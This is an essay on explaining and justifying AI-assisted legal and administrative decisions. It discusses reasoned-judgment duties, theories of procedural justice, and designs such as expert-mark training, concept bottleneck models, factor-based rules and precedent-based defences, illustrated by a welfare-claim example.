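A court has to address the kind of point that both notices omit. The right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to a reasoned judgment. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) cites *H. v. Belgium* (1987), among other cases. The Antwerp bar had struck off a lawyer, who applied for readmission, which Belgian law allowed in "exceptional circumstances". The bar council refused, stating only that there were none. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because the council had not explained why the circumstances he relied on were not exceptional.

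By that standard, "delinquent past credit obligations" would be a poor answer to someone who had explained that an illness caused the defaults. The decision-maker would have to say why the illness did not change the result. Courts don't have to answer every point in detail, but they must address the arguments that could decide the case.

Public authorities have similar duties. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions. The reasons must let the person affected know the justification for a measure and let a court review the measure. National authorities have comparable duties, mostly under their own law. American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision, as in *Chenery*.

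These duties require a legally valid ground but little account of how the decision was reached. A judge can comply with Article 6 by defending a result reached on a hunch. The GDPR and Regulation B put more emphasis on how the decision was reached than on whether its ground is valid. A lender can comply with either by accurately reporting a rule that it could not defend. When a judge or an official relies on a model, both kinds of duty become relevant, because the stated grounds may depend on a score that nobody has explained.

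### How faithful explanations of judicial AI must be

Courts already use such models. Metikoš and van Domselaar mention OxRec, which estimates the risk that inmates in Sweden will reoffend, and ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict case outcomes. ADELE gives users a general description of how it works but cannot explain a particular prediction. The GDPR's right to an explanation seldom applies to these tools, because a human judge makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers systems that help judges, though the doubts about its timing remain. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet clarified what a reasoned judgment requires when a judge uses AI.

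Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how faithful an explanation of judicial AI has to be. Metikoš and van Domselaar argue that this depends on why litigants should be able to contest a decision, and they compare several theories of fair procedure.

One theory, which they take from the legal economist Richard Posner, aims to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the courts. An explanation is then worth providing if

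$$\Delta p \times E > c$$

where *Δp* is the reduction in the probability of a wrong judgment, *E* the cost of a wrong judgment and *c* the cost of the explanation. If an explanation costs 50 euros per case and prevents one error in every 1,000 cases, it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 50,000 euros. An unfaithful explanation is a poor investment, since litigants who argue about the wrong factors will rarely find the real mistake. But the same calculation could justify an opaque system with no useful explanation, if it saved enough of the judges' time.

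Ronald Dworkin's theory does not allow that trade-off. He held that people have a right to win if the law is on their side, even when society would gain from their losing. An explanation should therefore help litigants find errors in their own case, which again favours faithful and specific explanations. But Dworkin did not think people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and most litigants and lawyers lack the skills to audit a model.

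Unfaithful explanations are easier to justify under theories based on dignity, which hold that litigants should take part in the proceedings as rational people, whether or not this improves the result. On this view, an approximation of the model may be enough if it gives the litigant reasons to discuss, and the main question is why the judge relied on the tool. This fits Zerilli and colleagues' objection to a double standard.

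The obvious objection is that a respectable explanation could then conceal a system's discrimination. Metikoš and van Domselaar give the example of a profiling tool that sorts litigants by ethnicity but is explained as unbiased. They reply on behalf of the dignity theorists that nobody may invent an explanation. This reply doesn't rule out plausible approximations, which can be wrong even if nobody invented them.

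Unfaithful explanations also damage participation itself. Suppose a risk tool rates a defendant as dangerous mainly because of their address, but the explanation cites their previous convictions. The defendant's lawyer will spend the hearing arguing that the convictions are old and minor. The judge may listen carefully and give good reasons in reply, yet the defendant will have had no chance to respond to the main factor behind the rating. Someone who values participation for its own sake should therefore want explanations to be faithful at least about the factors that mattered most.

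Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer a relational theory, in which the standard for a procedure is whether it treats people as equal members of society and gives them a voice. Under this theory, it matters whether litigants can use an explanation in practice, because the theory does not assume, as the dignity theories do, that they are self-sufficient and well informed. Most defendants could not test a risk tool even with a faithful explanation of it, so a court applying the relational theory would have to give them access to someone who could.

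## Building accepted reasons into a system

Developers can try to build a model that decides for accepted reasons from the start, instead of explaining a finished one. In 2019 the philosopher Scott Robbins argued that this plan makes machine learning unnecessary. In his view, an explanation of a loan refusal helps only someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and a lender who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program.

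Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations matter but not how much weight to give each. A law school could agree to judge applicants only by their college grades and an admissions test, and still need data to find the combination that selects the most talented students. This is a good answer for the law school, although the school would have to defend its measure of talent. It does not help with the welfare benefit, whose rules specify both the conditions and how to combine them. But even when the rules are complete, how to recognize that a condition is met may still have to be learned. For example, an ordinary program cannot tell from a claimant's letter whether the claimant is "absent from the UK".

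Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, goes further and denies that post hoc explanations have any ethical value. A doctor does not need an explanation of a verdict on a mole, because a biopsy can check it, but nobody can check a verdict that someone is the best candidate for a job, because people disagree about the considerations behind it. Robbins compares assessing an explanation of such a verdict to assessing a translation from a language one cannot read. The comparison goes too far, since people can change an input and see whether the output changes. Still, Robbins reasonably concludes that developers should avoid black boxes where interpretability is required.

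Four designs try to bring accepted reasons into the system itself. They differ in what people supply and what they leave to the computer.

| Design | People supply | The computer learns | Question it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on expert marks | Marks on what is relevant or irrelevant in each example | The rest of the rule | Does the model follow the right rule? |
| Concept bottleneck | A list of concepts and examples of each | To recognise the concepts and weigh them | Does the explanation match the model, and would an expert recognise the reasons? |
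| Factors and rules | Legal factors and the rule that combines them | To recognise the factors | Does the model follow the right rule, and do the reasons justify the decision? |
| Separate defence | Precedents, statutes or other norms | The decision itself | Do the reasons justify the decision? |

### Training on expert marks

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed that experts mark the parts of each training example that a model should ignore. During training, the computer measures how strongly a small change to each marked part would affect the output, and adjusts the model to weaken that effect. Apart from a standard term that keeps the model's internal numbers small, it minimises

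$$L = \text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2$$

Here *A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if an expert has marked part *d* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, *x<sub>nd</sub>* is the value of that part, *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the probability the model gives to answer *k*, and *λ*<sub>1</sub> sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues did not ask experts to mark relevant parts, because nobody knows in advance how large the effect of a relevant part should be. When a model is certain of its answer, a small change even to a relevant part should make little difference.

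They tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to 96%, the same as this kind of network achieves on images without squares. This is good evidence that the network had stopped using the squares, because it is based on the network's answers rather than on how its explanations look.

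Developers usually set a number like *λ*<sub>1</sub> by checking which value gives the highest accuracy on held-back examples. That fails here if those examples contain the same misleading squares. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing a value that makes the penalty and the prediction error roughly equal in size.

They also describe a procedure for cases in which nobody knows what to mark. The developer trains a model, marks as irrelevant whatever it relied on most, trains another, and repeats this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. This partly answers Robbins, because people can often recognise a bad reason they would not have thought to list. On the digits, one repetition restored normal accuracy.

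Many later methods reward a model for relying on what people marked as relevant, and these can fail without anyone noticing. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers of film reviews so that the attention weights in the last layer would match the marked words. They scored the match by AUC, on which a random ranking gets 50. Last-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6, but of two attribution methods not used in the training, one rose only from 59.0 to 64.5 and the other barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. The training had changed the layer that the developers were measuring, but the earlier layers probably still used other words.

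Ferreira and colleagues then forced a match with people's marks on a measure that covers all the layers. The two independent scores rose to 87.9 and 76.9, so these classifiers did rely more on the marked words. But their F1 score on the test reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1, apparently because people's marks had left out words that help predict a reviewer's opinion.

Marks are also an inefficient way to improve accuracy. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, trained models to identify the primary site of a cancer from 87,252 pathology reports. Adding 96,679 short passages that specialists had highlighted raised one model's accuracy from 0.885 to 0.888, while adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports raised it to 0.903. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that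 human marks could help a classifier in an unfamiliar subject area, but not consistently across tasks and models.

The method therefore works best for excluding a wrong reason that someone has already identified. Even then, the penalty covers only what the expert marked, so if a lender marks ethnicity as irrelevant, its model can still use postcodes as a proxy.

### Deciding from expert concepts

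A concept bottleneck model makes its decision in two steps. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with X-rays of arthritic knees. One network estimates ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, from the image. A second network predicts how severe the arthritis is from those ten estimates alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that estimate and the prediction will change accordingly.

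This design suits the law school in Babic and colleagues' reply, because people choose the considerations and the computer learns the weights. In grading the knees, the best bottleneck models were no less accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error in the severity grade of 0.418 compared with 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

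Koh and colleagues trained the two steps both independently and jointly. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concepts. In joint training, both networks learn together, so the concept estimates can shift in whatever way helps the final prediction. Joint training produced the 19.9% error on the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training.

Part of that advantage may come from information that does not belong in the concepts, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with two useless concepts. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only its estimates of whether each digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and a model given those answers could only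 guess. Their model was right 69% of the time. Its estimates were probabilities, which were slightly higher for a digit that looked a little like a 4, and the second network had learned to use these small differences to classify the digits.

Another of their experiments used three independent yes-or-no facts, and the correct output was "yes" if at least two of them were true. The model had concepts for only two. If both are true or both are false, they settle the answer, but half the time they disagree and the answer depends on the missing fact. A positive and a negative case are therefore indistinguishable in a quarter of all pairs, and the best possible AUC is

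$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.875$$

The model scored 0.999. The estimates for the two listed facts also contained information about the third.

Leakage would make the reason given to a refused borrower false, and the error would be very hard to detect. Suppose a lender's model estimates "unstable employment" at 0.62 for one applicant and 0.58 for another, and the difference reflects their postcodes. If that difference led the lender to refuse the first applicant, the lender would still cite employment, and the applicant would produce a contract to prove that the job is secure.

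Even accurate concepts can leak. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the outcome. The true values of these concepts should predict the outcome poorly, so if the model's estimates predict it better, the estimates contain extra information about it. But a low leakage score can also mean that the model does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more information about the outcome the estimated concepts contain than the true ones. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a design called ECBM only 0.0017, because ECBM predicts the outcome from the image instead of the concepts.

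Passing on only a yes or no for each concept removes the small differences between probabilities. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this is only a partial solution, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should accept some leakage because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model identifying reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless information about scales leaks through. The paper calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds properly when an expert corrects its concepts. It adds that when the list is incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either.

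This is persuasive for identifying bird and reptile species, where any visible clue is legitimate. In a legal decision, a consideration may be missing from the list because the law excludes it. Information that leaks in through the other concepts would then reintroduce the excluded consideration.

### Finding factors and applying rules

If the law already fixes how the considerations combine, people can write the second step by hand. Researchers in AI and law have long described cases by their factors, which are typical patterns of fact that favour one side. CATO, a system for trade secret disputes, has 26 factors. One favours the company suing if it had taken security measures, and another favours the defendant if anyone could have discovered the information by taking the product apart.

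Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Jack Mumford have combined factors with machine learning for cases under the European Convention on Human Rights. A language model reads the description of a case and identifies the factors, and explicit rules then derive the outcome. Lawyers can read the rules in full. The rules take only definite factors as input, so they cannot use extra information carried by small differences in probability.

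The reasons justify the decision only if the rules state the law correctly, and it is easy to make mistakes when translating law into formulas. Steging and colleagues published the six welfare conditions both in English and as formulas. The English version allows capital of up to £3,000, but the formula requires less than £3,000, so a claimant with exactly £3,000 qualifies only under the English version. A careful reader can find this error in a few minutes, whereas finding it in a trained network would require a test designed to detect it.

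An explicit rule can also come from data rather than a legal source. *RLJP* (2025) describes a system that predicts the statute, charge and prison term using logical rules that it derives from recurring patterns in similar past cases. A lawyer can read and reject such a rule, which is an advantage over a black box. But the rule could still omit a condition that seldom decides a case, as the welfare networks did.

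The remaining difficulty is finding the factors. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested whether three small open language models represent CATO's factors internally. They had another model write about 7,000 short passages, each illustrating a factor, and human review confirmed the labels on 217 of the 220 passages checked. A simple classifier could then identify each factor from the models' activations almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.998).

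But a classifier that counted only words and pairs of words did almost as well, so the result cannot show whether the models recognise the legal pattern or just the phrases that usually express it. CATO has separate factors for information that someone *could* obtain by taking a product apart and information that the defendant actually obtained that way. In the smallest model, the same internal feature, number 20148, is the best single feature for both factors. The full activations did separate the factors, but a developer who relied on that one feature might mistake a method that was available for the one the defendant used.

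Real judgments are harder than these passages because they contain many factors at once and often leave them implicit. A longer list of factors does not always help. In *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a language model helped extract factors for predicting judgments. For one group of offences, accuracy was 2.85% higher with 10 to 14 factors than with fewer than five, but the gains levelled off beyond that.

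### A welfare claim in the hybrid design

Suppose a woman of 70 claims the cost of visiting her husband, an in-patient at a hospital 10 miles from her home. Her letter mentions that she had spent four months in Spain nursing her sister and flew back when he fell ill. The system checks the six conditions:

| Condition | Where the fact comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pensionable age | Date of birth | Met |
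| Four of five contributions | Payment records | Met |
| Married to the patient | Marriage certificate | Met |
| Not absent from the UK | A language model reads her letter | Not met |
| Capital within the limit | Bank statement | Met |
| Right distance for an in-patient | Two addresses | Met |

The rule requires all six, so the system refuses the claim and gives her absence as the reason. This reason is a valid legal ground that any official would recognise, and it accurately describes how the rule produced the result.

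It does not show why the system classified her as absent. In the data that Steging and colleagues published, "Absent" is true or false for each claimant, but here someone has to decide what it means. It could refer to the day she applied, the period of the visits or where she normally lives. A language model trained on earlier claims can produce an answer even if nobody has decided this. If most past claimants who mentioned a foreign country were absent, the model may have learned to treat the word "Spain" as proof of absence.

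The gap between explanation and justification is therefore now limited to one word, "absence", instead of the whole decision. An explanation of the language model's answer might be unfaithful, the model might have learned the wrong test for absence, and its reasons might look strange to an official or have no basis in law.

Confining the problem to one word is still an improvement. The claimant knows what to dispute, and an official who accepts her argument can correct the entry and rerun the rule. A tester can replace "Spain" with "Scotland", or four months with four days, and see whether the entry changes. Nobody could have corrected a single condition this way in the original networks.

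The structure of the rule also affects who suffers from mistakes. If a system had to judge all six conditions from documents and got each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, an eligible person would be paid only if it made no mistakes. The chance of that is 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or 88.6%, so more than one eligible claimant in nine would be refused. Someone who fails exactly one condition would have only a 1.8% chance of being paid by mistake, because the system would have to get that condition wrong and the other five right. An agency that uses this design should therefore have a person review refusals more carefully than approvals, especially when the refusal depends on a learned entry.

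### Defending the decision separately

The remaining design leaves the model unchanged and adds a component to justify the model's output. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer hold that a justification must appeal to a norm independent of the system and provide evidence that the decision meets it. With a similar aim, Wehnert proposes gathering sources for and against what a language model has written.

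Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma (2022) base the defence on precedent. They treat the model's training examples as past cases. One side cites a past case with the same outcome, the other side points out relevant differences or cites a case that went the other way, and the first side tries to answer. The method does not need access to the model's inner workings. They tried it on three datasets and found that one of the main problems was choosing among many possible explanations.

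A precedent can be cited for its similarity or because it settles the new case. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) represents a case as a set of factors *F* and a winner. Let *F<sup>p</sup>* be the factors that favour the plaintiff, who is suing, and *F<sup>d</sup>* those that favour the defendant. On a common view, a precedent that the plaintiff won settles a new case if

$$F^{p}_{\text{old}} \subseteq F^{p}_{\text{new}} \quad \text{and} \quad F^{d}_{\text{new}} \subseteq F^{d}_{\text{old}}$$

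This means that the new plaintiff has every advantage the old one had, and the new defendant has none that the old one lacked. Consider two invented precedents and a new dispute about a trade secret:

| | Confidentiality agreement (helps plaintiff) | Security measures (helps plaintiff) | Plaintiff told outsiders (helps defendant) | Product reveals the secret (helps defendant) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
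| Case A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Plaintiff |
| Case B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defendant |
| New dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Neither precedent settles the dispute. If the model decides for the plaintiff, the component can cite Case A, but the defendant can reply that the plaintiff in that case had not told outsiders. If the model decides for the defendant, the component can cite Case B, but the plaintiff can reply that Case B involved no confidentiality agreement. The two defences are equally good, so a reader who sees only one of them can't tell from it which side should win.

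A developer can check for this by having the component generate a defence of the opposite outcome as well. If the plaintiff in the new dispute had not told outsiders, Case A would settle it, and these precedents would not support an equally strong defence of the other outcome. If both defences are equally strong, the law as represented by the precedents does not settle the question, and a person should decide it. Publishing only the defence of the model's choice would conceal that the question is unsettled.

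Language models can draft defences in ordinary prose with citations, but a citation does not guarantee that the source supports the conclusion. Some of the bar examination answers that Liao collected cited the governing provision but reached a wrong conclusion that it did not support. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, models often kept their verdicts after losing the legal support for them, and a model that does this is a poor judge of whether such support exists.

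When a separate component writes the defence of a decision, the source it cites must support the decision but need not have caused it. A lawyer can check this support by comparing the source with the facts, without knowing anything about the model. But the component cannot show that the model ignored a forbidden ground such as ethnicity, so checking for that requires testing the model itself.
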